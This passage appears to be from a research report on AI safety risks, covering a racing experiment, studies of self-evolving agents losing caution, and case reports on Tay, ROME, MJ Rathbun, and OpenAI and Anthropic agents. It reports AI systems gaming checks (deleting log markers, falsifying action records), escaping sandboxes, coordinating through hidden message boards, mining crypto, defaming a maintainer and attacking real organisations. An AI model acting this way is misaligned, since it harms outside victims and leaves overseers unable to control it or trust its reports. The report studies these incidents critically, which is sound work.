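Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. But from the second round on, players chose the unsafe option about equally often, 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. A second prediction, that people's general taste for risk would matter, also failed. Before racing, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, and this choice did not predict how unsafely they raced.

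The table suggests one reason for the first failure. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival, as in the two-team model at a setback risk of 0.6. At 10%, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Players in that group chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time.

That is the direction the theory predicts, and a simple comparison with either of the other groups just reaches statistical significance. But the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. In a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and the pairing of players, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

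### Following the rival

In exploratory analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They chose these analyses after seeing the data, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, among players who had just played safely themselves, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe option to about 65%.

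The type of model originally registered for the study supports this less strongly. It allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, and the coefficient drops to 0.282, narrowly missing the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from players responding to each other's moves.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to make unsafe choices, the effect that gave the paper its title, is weaker. In the fullest regression, each step of lead reduces the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter if both players have just played safely (p = 0.048). The effect is no longer significant when the regression omits the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113), and its sign reverses in a simpler regression without interaction terms. Even in the fullest regression, a lead does not reduce the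 odds of an unsafe choice for players who have just made one.

The paper also fits a model with four simple strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move. The model reproduces the overall pattern but fits best when players respond only weakly to what they earn, so noise accounts for much of their behavior in the model.

Paid volunteers provide only indirect evidence about laboratories, but they can show whether people who know the rules and can see their rival behave as a theory assumes. These volunteers apparently matched their rivals, as the theory of races suggests, but responded surprisingly little to the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk. This is a reason to doubt that a threat of losses alone would slow a race.

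The experiment can't show that competition makes people careless, because every player had a competitor and there was no comparison group developing the same technology alone. The players also risked only their own winnings, while a laboratory's mistakes can hurt customers and strangers. A laboratory has a reputation, lawyers and staff who may object, and it seldom sees a rival's precautions as clearly as these players saw each other's moves. Some of these differences would make a real developer more careful than a volunteer and others less careful, so the 1.8 figure shouldn't be applied to companies.

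### Models that train themselves

Experiments on agents require less extrapolation, because the program in the laboratory can be the same one that a shop installs. Shao and colleagues ran the widest set of these experiments, testing changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow separately.

For the model, they studied self-training, in which a model makes up its own exercises and learns from attempting them. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between proposing programming problems and trying to solve them, without any examples supplied by people. A computer runs the code to check each answer, and reinforcement learning rewards both correct solutions and problems of useful difficulty.

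Shao and colleagues gave harmful requests to models with 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after this training. All the models became less safe, even though the exercises contained nothing openly harmful. When they ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, its safety declined gradually.

They found a similar loss in SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises whatever it has recently failed at. The original agent refused harmful instructions and stayed away from phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. After training, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

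The Absolute-Zero results are hard to interpret because some of the models were "base" versions, which have had little training to refuse requests. If such a model gets better at answering questions in general, it may give more harmful answers simply because more of its answers are competent.

### Memory and the refund habit

The memory experiment started with a much safer coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model with 480 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues had the agent work through a collection of real software faults three times, summarising useful strategies as it went. They then asked it to write 160 pieces of malicious code, with and without access to those strategies.

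The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its memory and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful results rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, or from one request to 33. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent with memory neither refused nor succeeded, so its attempts increased more than the harm it did. The model's parameters did not change, and the strategies were about fixing bugs.

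In a second test, the researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance to study agents that learn the wrong lesson from success, as the refund agent does. Each case contained a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance and deep breathing had worked well before, and the agent recommended them to a user who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model did so in any of the cases.

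The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the 60% measures how agents use a misleading memory, not how often they would build one. To see the habit form, they simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds with ten questions. It behaved well until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The habit began between rounds 50 and 60, when, according to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

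The result comes from only one simulated agent and ten questions, so the exact round means little, but a change this sudden could easily happen between two of the shop's weekly tests. *MemEvoBench* (2026) is a later benchmark that tests for the build-up of biased feedback in memory and covers 36 types of risk.

### Tools and workflow

An agent that writes its own tools can also save a mistake and use it again. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive file, and might write a tool to do so. It then had to unpack another archive, which might contain a file path designed to overwrite something important. Reusing the tool was dangerous if it didn't check for such paths.

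The eight models tested failed to make and reuse tools safely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The "over 76%" in the study's introduction is GPT-4o's result, slightly overstated. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Language models often write insecure code anyway, so an agent that wrote fresh code for each task might do just as badly, and we can't tell from these rates alone how much of the problem comes from keeping tools.

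The study also tested whether agents would adopt dangerous tools from outside. The researchers hid malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each project into a tool. The best model refused only 7.3% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused just one. These results are alarming for anyone whose agent chooses its own software. However, the test measures how carefully a model inspects code on one occasion, and an agent could fail it without changing over time.

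The workflow experiment changed how an agent organised its work on programming problems. A program called AFlow started with a single step that produced an answer and searched for a better workflow. After 20 rounds of improvement, Shao and colleagues took the best one, which had no obviously dangerous features. It made three independent attempts at a problem, then selected or combined them into one answer.

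They then gave the old and new workflows the 160 requests for malicious code. The old one refused 36.3% and the new one 5.6%, while harmful successes rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow's last step tended to pick the most detailed attempt. In one example, it chose a version that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed text to simulate the contact. The most complete answer is usually the best one for ordinary programming, which is presumably why the search kept this step.

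### How much the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for all four kinds of change. For memory, they told the agent that its notes were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. For the workflow, they told the last step to pay attention to safety. The results on the requests for malicious code were:

| What changed | Measure | Before evolution | After evolution | With the remedy |
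|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful success | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful success | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The remedies recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. In the 40 cases with misleading histories, the same warning about memory reduced bad decisions from 71.8% to 51.4%. For one self-trained model, a short round of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the model's starting level.

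The instruction about outside tools worked much better. When the researchers told agents to assess each project and refuse unsafe ones, the best model's refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69.0%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's rose from 2.7% to 68.5%. So these models could recognise much of the malicious code but did not check for it until told to. Even the best model still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects, and one bad tool may be enough to cause harm. The share of harmless projects that agents rejected after the warning would also be useful to know, since an agent that refused everything would score perfectly.

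Shao and colleagues suspect three common causes: safety training that wears off easily, too much trust in outside material and past experience, and a drive to finish the task that grows stronger with each success. The limited success of the reminders doesn't show which of these hypotheses is right.

### A version that removed the evidence

In all these experiments, the agents lost something that their scores did not measure. A self-improving system can also damage the measurement itself, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported about their own system in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

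The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. A coding agent rewrites its own code, and each new version attempts a set of programming problems. The system archives the versions that can still edit code and builds further versions from them, favoring those with high scores. It changes only the code around the language model, not the model itself. Over 80 rounds, the share of software faults the system could fix rose from 20% to 50%.

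In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its language model from making up the results of tests it had never run, which it sometimes did when inputs were very long. To detect this automatically, they made the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If the model produced those markers in its own text, it was imitating a tool. Each version of the agent could score up to 2 points for using its tools and not imitating them.

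One version scored 1.67 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it did so by removing the markers from the logging code, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The check then had nothing to detect, though the problem remained unsolved. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during this run. Such cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible.

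This was one version in an experiment that scored each agent on only three tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they produced, and the sandbox and time limits remained in place. But the cheating version's perfect score gave it a better chance of becoming a parent than the honest version had. A refund agent that could edit the complaints log might similarly learn to improve its record by deleting complaints.

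### Harmless experience and newer agents

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* examined whether experience can do damage without being misleading. The researchers let agents built on seven models collect notes from harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing simulated housework, and then gave the agents harmful requests. Every model carried out more of these requests with the notes than without them, although its parameters had not changed.

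Long prompts can confuse a language model, so the researchers ran a useful control. They took the notes out and padded the agent's instructions to the same length. These are the percentages of harmful web requests that the agents carried out:

| Model | Without notes | With notes | With padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
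| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Padding had little effect, so the content of the notes must have caused most of the increase. The notes cover how to get things done but rarely when to stop. Giving an agent more notes at once made it less safe, and its safety did not recover during tests of up to 800 steps.

The researchers also read cases where the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some notes described an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. Others encouraged the agent to continue with routine steps. In a third group, the agent had learned the right output format from the notes and could now complete a harmful task it had previously failed at. This last group made up only 5% of the cases for GPT-4o on web tasks but 39% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet on household tasks. Some of the measured loss of safety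 therefore comes from the agent becoming more competent. The harm to a victim would be the same, but a remedy that only restores caution would not address this cause.

Adding notes about past refusals largely prevented the decline but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Should Agents Remember?* that lessons agents write for themselves often help with similar tasks but do harm when the similarity is superficial.

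*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and compared each self-evolving agent with a copy that could not change. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The self-evolving agents first worked on ordinary tasks and could update their instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then stopped the updates and tested whether the agents would, for example, send private details to the wrong person. One agent had written a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

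The evolving agents had 316 safety failures in 720 tests and their twins had none, but this headline result greatly exaggerates the difference. The researchers used an automated search to rewrite the tasks until an evolving agent failed while its twin stayed safe, so the twins' zero is largely a result of that selection. The search shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

A fairer comparison includes all the test tasks that the search tried. Across these tasks, the evolving agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their twins in 833 (24%). The difference is far too large to be chance, but the search was looking for tasks that make evolving agents fail, so even this gap of 8 percentage points may be larger than it would be in everyday use. The twins, which had not evolved at all, still failed three quarters as often as the evolving agents.

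Owners would also have noticed the benefits before the harm. In the selected tests, evolving agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins, so an owner who tracked only completed tasks would have seen a clear improvement.

### Self-evolution or any further training

These losses may have little to do with self-evolution, since any further training might cause them. The evidence differs between changes to a model's parameters and changes to its memory or tools.

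Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples, can weaken a model's refusals. Das and colleagues cite 2023 work by Qi and colleagues, who found that this can happen even when the user means no harm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found at most a small effect from harmless data. A Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on such data and 79% afterwards, a difference within the margin of error. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the model complied with 38% of the requests, up from 13% before.

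Shao and colleagues compared the self-trained models with their earlier versions. That comparison can't show whether self-training caused the decline in Absolute-Zero, which may result from long training on code. To find out whether self-training makes the decline worse, researchers would need to train a second copy of the same model for just as long on exercises chosen by people.

Jiang's survey of multimodal agents describes a stricter control, which it calls a fixed loop. A fixed-loop system also learns repeatedly from its own attempts, but its goals, scoring and update method come from outside. The survey points out that without such matched comparisons, nobody can tell whether an improvement comes from self-evolution. The comparisons are also needed to tell whether self-evolution caused a loss of safety.

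Further training can't explain the results for memory and tools, because there wasn't any. The padding test and the unchanging twins also make long prompts and bad luck unlikely explanations. But it may not matter much that the agent wrote the notes itself. In the 40 cases about misleading success, researchers had written the histories, and the agents still went wrong. A shop might get a similar result by giving a fixed agent a manual containing only success stories.

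The most plausible reading is that learning to complete tasks tends to weaken caution, whoever directs the learning. Self-evolution makes this harder to control because it removes the person who would choose the examples. Somebody at the shop could read a manual before giving it to the agent, but if the agent adds a note after every customer, nobody will read the notes unless the shop assigns someone to do it.

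### Older, smaller and current models

The evidence on self-training is the least up to date. To study it, Shao and colleagues mostly tested models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, from a generation now about two years old. Their results are a reason to test larger models, but a poor basis for estimating how much safety a current model would lose.

The evidence on memory covers a wider range of models, and neither size nor skill seems to offer much protection. The coding agent whose refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points ran on a very large model. Among the agents with harmless experience collected in advance, the share of harmful web requests carried out rose from 17% to 23% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and from 65% to 77% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Claude-4.5-Sonnet was safer throughout, but its rate rose proportionally more, by about a third compared with less than a fifth for Qwen3-8B.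 In the tests with misleading histories, GPT-5 made the fewest bad decisions of the seven models, and Gemini-2.5-Pro, also a leading model at the time, made the most.

Results from Das and colleagues suggest that the problem persists in models released in 2026. In their selected tests, agents built on GPT 5.6 Luna failed 30.0% of the time, those on Grok 4.3 40.8%, and those on Kimi K2.5 60.8%. The ranking is only a rough guide, because the rates partly reflect how well the search found each model's weaknesses, and Kimi K2.5 judged all three. None of these experiments included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

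A better model might also adopt behavior that an older one developed. Zhang and colleagues ran the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with agent code that had evolved using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer model scored 19.0% with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code. Useful tools and workflows can therefore outlast the model that produced them, and harmful ones may too. If the shop upgrades its refund agent to a safer model but keeps the old notes, the new agent could act from the start on the notes' claim that refunds earn good ratings.

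## Case reports of systems that went beyond their intended limits

The experiments on self-changing agents took place in sandboxes with invented customers, so they harmed no one. Outside the laboratory, several systems have exceeded their limits and affected other people. If open, loosely run projects are the main source of trouble, most cases should come from them. For each case, it helps to know whether the system was learning at the time, who set its limits, which limit was missing or failed, who noticed the problem, and when the public found out.

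### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young American adults, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company said Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day Tay was posting racist abuse and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. The posts were public, so people could notice the problem without special monitoring. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised. He wrote that the team had built filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users, but had overlooked a weakness that a coordinated group exploited.

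Some of Tay's worst posts were sentences that users had asked it to repeat, which a program that never learned anything could also have done. Other offensive replies came without such a request and may have reflected what Tay had picked up from its users. People often cite Tay as a machine that learned to be racist, but outsiders can't tell how much the learning contributed because Lee's apology did not explain the weakness.

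Lee also mentioned XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot that about 40 million people in China were using. The company's earlier success may have made the new release look safer than it was.

### ROME and the firewall alerts

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, a programming agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team trained by reinforcement learning while it ran code in sandboxes.

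A firewall run by Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of violations from servers being used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic was an attempt to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside intruder. When the violations kept recurring, the engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs also showed that the agent had started the actions itself.

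In the most striking case, the agent opened a connection from a cloud server to an outside computer, using a method that can bypass checks on incoming traffic. It also diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

The team attributes this behaviour to reinforcement learning, which is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. Mining did not help the agent complete its tasks, so it is unclear why training would have strengthened it. If training had strengthened the behaviour, the violations should also have become more frequent, but they recurred with no clear pattern over time. The agent could have learned the behaviour before reinforcement learning began, from the large body of code and recorded agent sessions that the team used earlier. Testing the earlier model on the same tasks, with the same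 network access, would help settle this. The team does not report when the alerts occurred or how many runs were affected.

The engineers' main remedy was to change the training. They gathered and wrote scenarios with hidden hazards, and built an automated system that added such hazards to ordinary tasks. In a coding task, for instance, the agent might be able to take a shortcut by altering protected system files. The engineers then produced a safe solution to each scenario for use in later training.

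Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported in March 2026 that the team had also tightened the restrictions on the model. *Let It Flow* describes network limits for each sandbox, but as a feature of the team's platform, not a response to the alerts. Safety training makes an attempt less likely, while a network limit can stop one if the limit holds. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, a short round of safety training recovered only a little of what one self-trained model had lost.

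### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work on a computer with little supervision.

In a short note, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) describes how the affair began. The agent offered a minor speed improvement for a task labelled suitable for beginners. The code was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his supposed prejudice.

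Shambaugh then investigated in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He found that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack 8 hours in. This suggests that no person was typing, but somebody could still have ordered the attack.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator said they supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent passed on other people's comments, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

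The operator limited the agent to an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. Other people had no comparable protection, because the agent could publish whatever it wrote without a person reading it first. In the race models, developers have too little reason to take care when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did here.

Whether MJ Rathbun also changed by itself depends on its identity file, a page of plain English that told the agent who it was and how to behave. The operator sent Shambaugh a copy. The Shamblog's post on the operator gives these clues about where its lines came from:

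| Line in the file | Probable origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is a "scientific programming God" | The operator | A grammatical slip and a distinctly human voice |
| "Champion Free Speech" | Disputed | The line misspells "amendment", as a person might, but the operator could not say when it appeared |
| "Don't stand down" | Unknown | The operator could not say when it appeared |
| An invitation to the agent to update the file | OpenClaw | The default file already tells agents to edit themselves |

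Many other lines resemble AI writing, so the agent may have written them itself, but they could also have come from the default file. The operator said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, the social network for agents, and might have picked up some of its attitudes there, but an anonymous operator has an obvious interest in saying so. The file also told the agent to inform its user of any change, so either the agent ignored that line, the operator ignored the messages, or the agent edited the file less than the operator implied.

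Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. In the first case, he thought it most likely that the operator wrote several combative lines in the agent's file and the agent added or changed others. These are the estimates of one victim, though a careful one who also set out the evidence against them. A dated record of every version of the file would have shown whether the agent edited it, and such a record is easy to save.

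### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI keeps its strongest models secret and employs security staff to watch over them. It is nearly the opposite of the anonymous hobbyist with a combative agent that critics of an open field would expect to find.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. The company had left off the safeguards used in its products so that it could measure what the models could do without them. Most of the trouble came from agents running an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. Others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

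The sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents used this service to exchange messages and exploited weaknesses in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined an attack. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

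Many of these agents had been given unsolvable tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They could have cheated without the attack, because they had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of setting up the board. But they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers.

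The models' parameters stayed fixed because this was a test, but the message board worked as a shared memory, so a trick that one agent discovered was soon available to hundreds. One trick let agents falsify parts of the record of their own actions. METR found signs of this trick in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale.

In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described searching its records of earlier training for the origin of the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, so training strengthened the cheating. During one of the runs that produced the research model, agents probed off-limits parts of their environment more and more often. Unauthorised communication between agents remained about as frequent overall as before, but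 the more serious kind rose sharply.

This is the best evidence of uncontrolled development among these cases, because a lasting habit that nobody had chosen developed during reinforcement learning. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's own analysis, and METR's investigation did not cover training.

The company also missed several chances to intervene:

- On 8 May, an agent in training tried to get round the network block because its task required files it could not reach.
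- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the message board and some of the forbidden access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to message traffic from an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the package service, staff found that it had been taken over. They shut it down and closed the gaps they knew of.
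- On 7 July, the tests resumed. Agents had a new message board the next day.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Removing the broken tasks might therefore have prevented much of the cheating, even without a better sandbox.

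Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in first and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack with its own agents. OpenAI made that connection on 20 July, after a new alert on its own systems, and told the public the next day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

### Anthropic's tests on the real internet

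OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a seventh, from January.

In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests. Claude therefore didn't have to break out of a restricted environment to reach the internet. The instructions also didn't list the systems it was allowed to attack.

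Four models were involved. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package remained there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task.

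Nobody noticed the intrusions at the time, including the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July. The public learned of three incidents on 30 July and of the fourth on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. By September, it had replayed the runs from various points while changing the evidence shown to the model. Mythos 5 kept attacking even as the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Anthropic now also attributed the incidents to two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and they were reckless in pursuing their task.

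The replays also undermined Anthropic's encouraging observation in July that its most recent model was the one that stopped, because that model kept going in most of them.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic found no sign that training had made the problem grow. It saw biased reasoning in some reinforcement learning records, but no more often at the end of training than at the beginning, and it could not identify a single cause. None of the models was learning during the tests either. These incidents were serious, but they show capable systems exceeding their limits rather than drifting.

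A correct network setting would have prevented all four cases, but it would not have helped in a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that testers in that case had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it took unauthorised actions online.

### Whether openness was the cause

| Case | Learning at the time | Who set the limits | What was missing or failed | Who noticed | When the public learned |
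|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Partly, to an unknown extent | Microsoft | Adequate filtering of what users taught it or told it to repeat | Twitter users | At once, March 2016 |
| ROME | Yes, by reinforcement learning | Alibaba-affiliated team | Control of outgoing network traffic | A cloud firewall | In the team's 2025 paper |
| MJ Rathbun | Possibly, through its identity file | Anonymous operator | Review before publication | The victim | Within days, February 2026 |
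| OpenAI's agents | Not in the test, but in earlier training | OpenAI | Isolation of the sandboxes, and action on early alerts | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | July 2026 |
| Anthropic's tests | No | Anthropic and Irregular | Network isolation, which was never in place | Anthropic, months later | July and September 2026 |

Such failures can happen without open publication. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the models involved under their own control, and their agents still broke into other organisations. Money and expertise didn't prevent the failures either. If anything, the closed laboratories had the more dangerous systems, because they were testing the strongest models with safeguards removed.

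These cases provide much less evidence about the other feature of an open field, the freedom to enter it. Neither company needed a licence to train its models or run these tests. A supporter of licensing could argue that an inspector would have asked whether the network was really closed, and the cases neither confirm nor refute that. They also don't show whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic was to blame, since people can fail to check a network setting even when they have plenty of time.

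Openness made a clearer difference after things went wrong. OpenAI could shut down its research model, and Anthropic could search its records and warn the victims. Shambaugh had no idea whom to contact and had to ask an anonymous stranger to switch off the agent, MJ Rathbun. But because the agent worked in public, Shambaugh could reconstruct its activity within days from data that anyone could download. At OpenAI, by contrast, the warning signs began in May, and outsiders learned of them only in August.

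### What a handful of cases can't establish

Large laboratories keep detailed logs and attract journalists. A small business may never find out that its agent misbehaved, and has little reason to announce it if it does. The table therefore can't show whether open or closed projects fail more often. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents that aren't in the table, across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log such events systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst.

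Most of the accounts come from people with interests to protect. Anthropic's own correction shows how much a first explanation can change in six weeks. Outside investigators help, but they work under constraints. METR took no payment from OpenAI, and the two agreed on the questions, most of which closely followed ones METR had already published. But OpenAI chose the period under study and could remove confidential information. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it called unreliable. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

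The reports also rarely count the runs in which nothing happened. Anthropic's figures are an exception, but the rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but many of those runs may have had no open connection, and the search had missed at least one incident. When Anthropic later rebuilt the situation in a simulation, with no permitted way to complete the task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The first rate measures how often the circumstances arose and the model then misbehaved, while the simulation measures how often a model misbehaved once the circumstances were in place. A shop estimating the risk from its own refund agent would also need to know how often its customers create such circumstances, and none of these cases provides that information.

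## What surveys show about disclosure and open release

Case reports cover only projects where something went wrong and somebody noticed. Surveys also cover ordinary projects, so they give a better idea of how many developers take precautions. Most surveys, however, count what developers have published, so they miss any sandbox a firm doesn't mention and don't show whether the ones described are secure.

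### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be able to act with little supervision, handle general tasks and work without programming by its user. It also had to attract a lot of public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its maker, its abilities and the ways to stop it. They used public information and corrections from developers, and ran no tests of their own.

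The survey has no information for 227 of its 1,350 fields. Eight fields for each of the 30 agents covered safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of these 240 were empty. These fields made up 18% of the total but almost 60% of the empty ones. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in only one.

The gaps were larger for types of agent that work with less supervision. On the index's autonomy scale, the user makes the decisions at level 1 and only watches at level 5.

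| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Empty safety fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 12 | Levels 1–3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4–5 | 60% |
| Workplace platforms | 13 | Levels 3–5 once running | 66% |

Differences in disclosure may depend more on the type of company than on how autonomous its agent is. Several of the chat assistants come from companies that train their own models and already publish long safety reports. Makers of workplace platforms mostly report on data security and legal compliance, and often let the customer set limits on the agent.

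Only nine of the 30 agents had a documented sandbox or similar isolation. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four could run autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some workplace platforms, the owner could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole installation. This gives the owner a strong reason to hesitate when only one agent is misbehaving.

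Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than only of the model inside it, for four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index website puts 13 of the 30 agents at the highest levels of autonomy, so nine of those had no such evaluation. For 25 agents, the researchers found no internal safety results. Developers had published capability scores for nine agents, but often without matching information about safety.

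An evaluation of a model alone can be a poor guide to how an agent built on it will behave. In *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 when it ran inside Claude Code and 53 inside Codex. These scores measure ability, but a surrounding program that affects ability this much could easily affect safety too.

### How to read an empty field

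Staufer and colleagues wrote "none" only when they could confirm that something was absent, and "none found" when they could not. A "none found" entry therefore doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% replied at all, and companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The silence is slightly suspicious, because a firm with good safeguards had an easy opportunity to report them. But some firms prefer to keep security details private, and others may have ignored the researchers' email.

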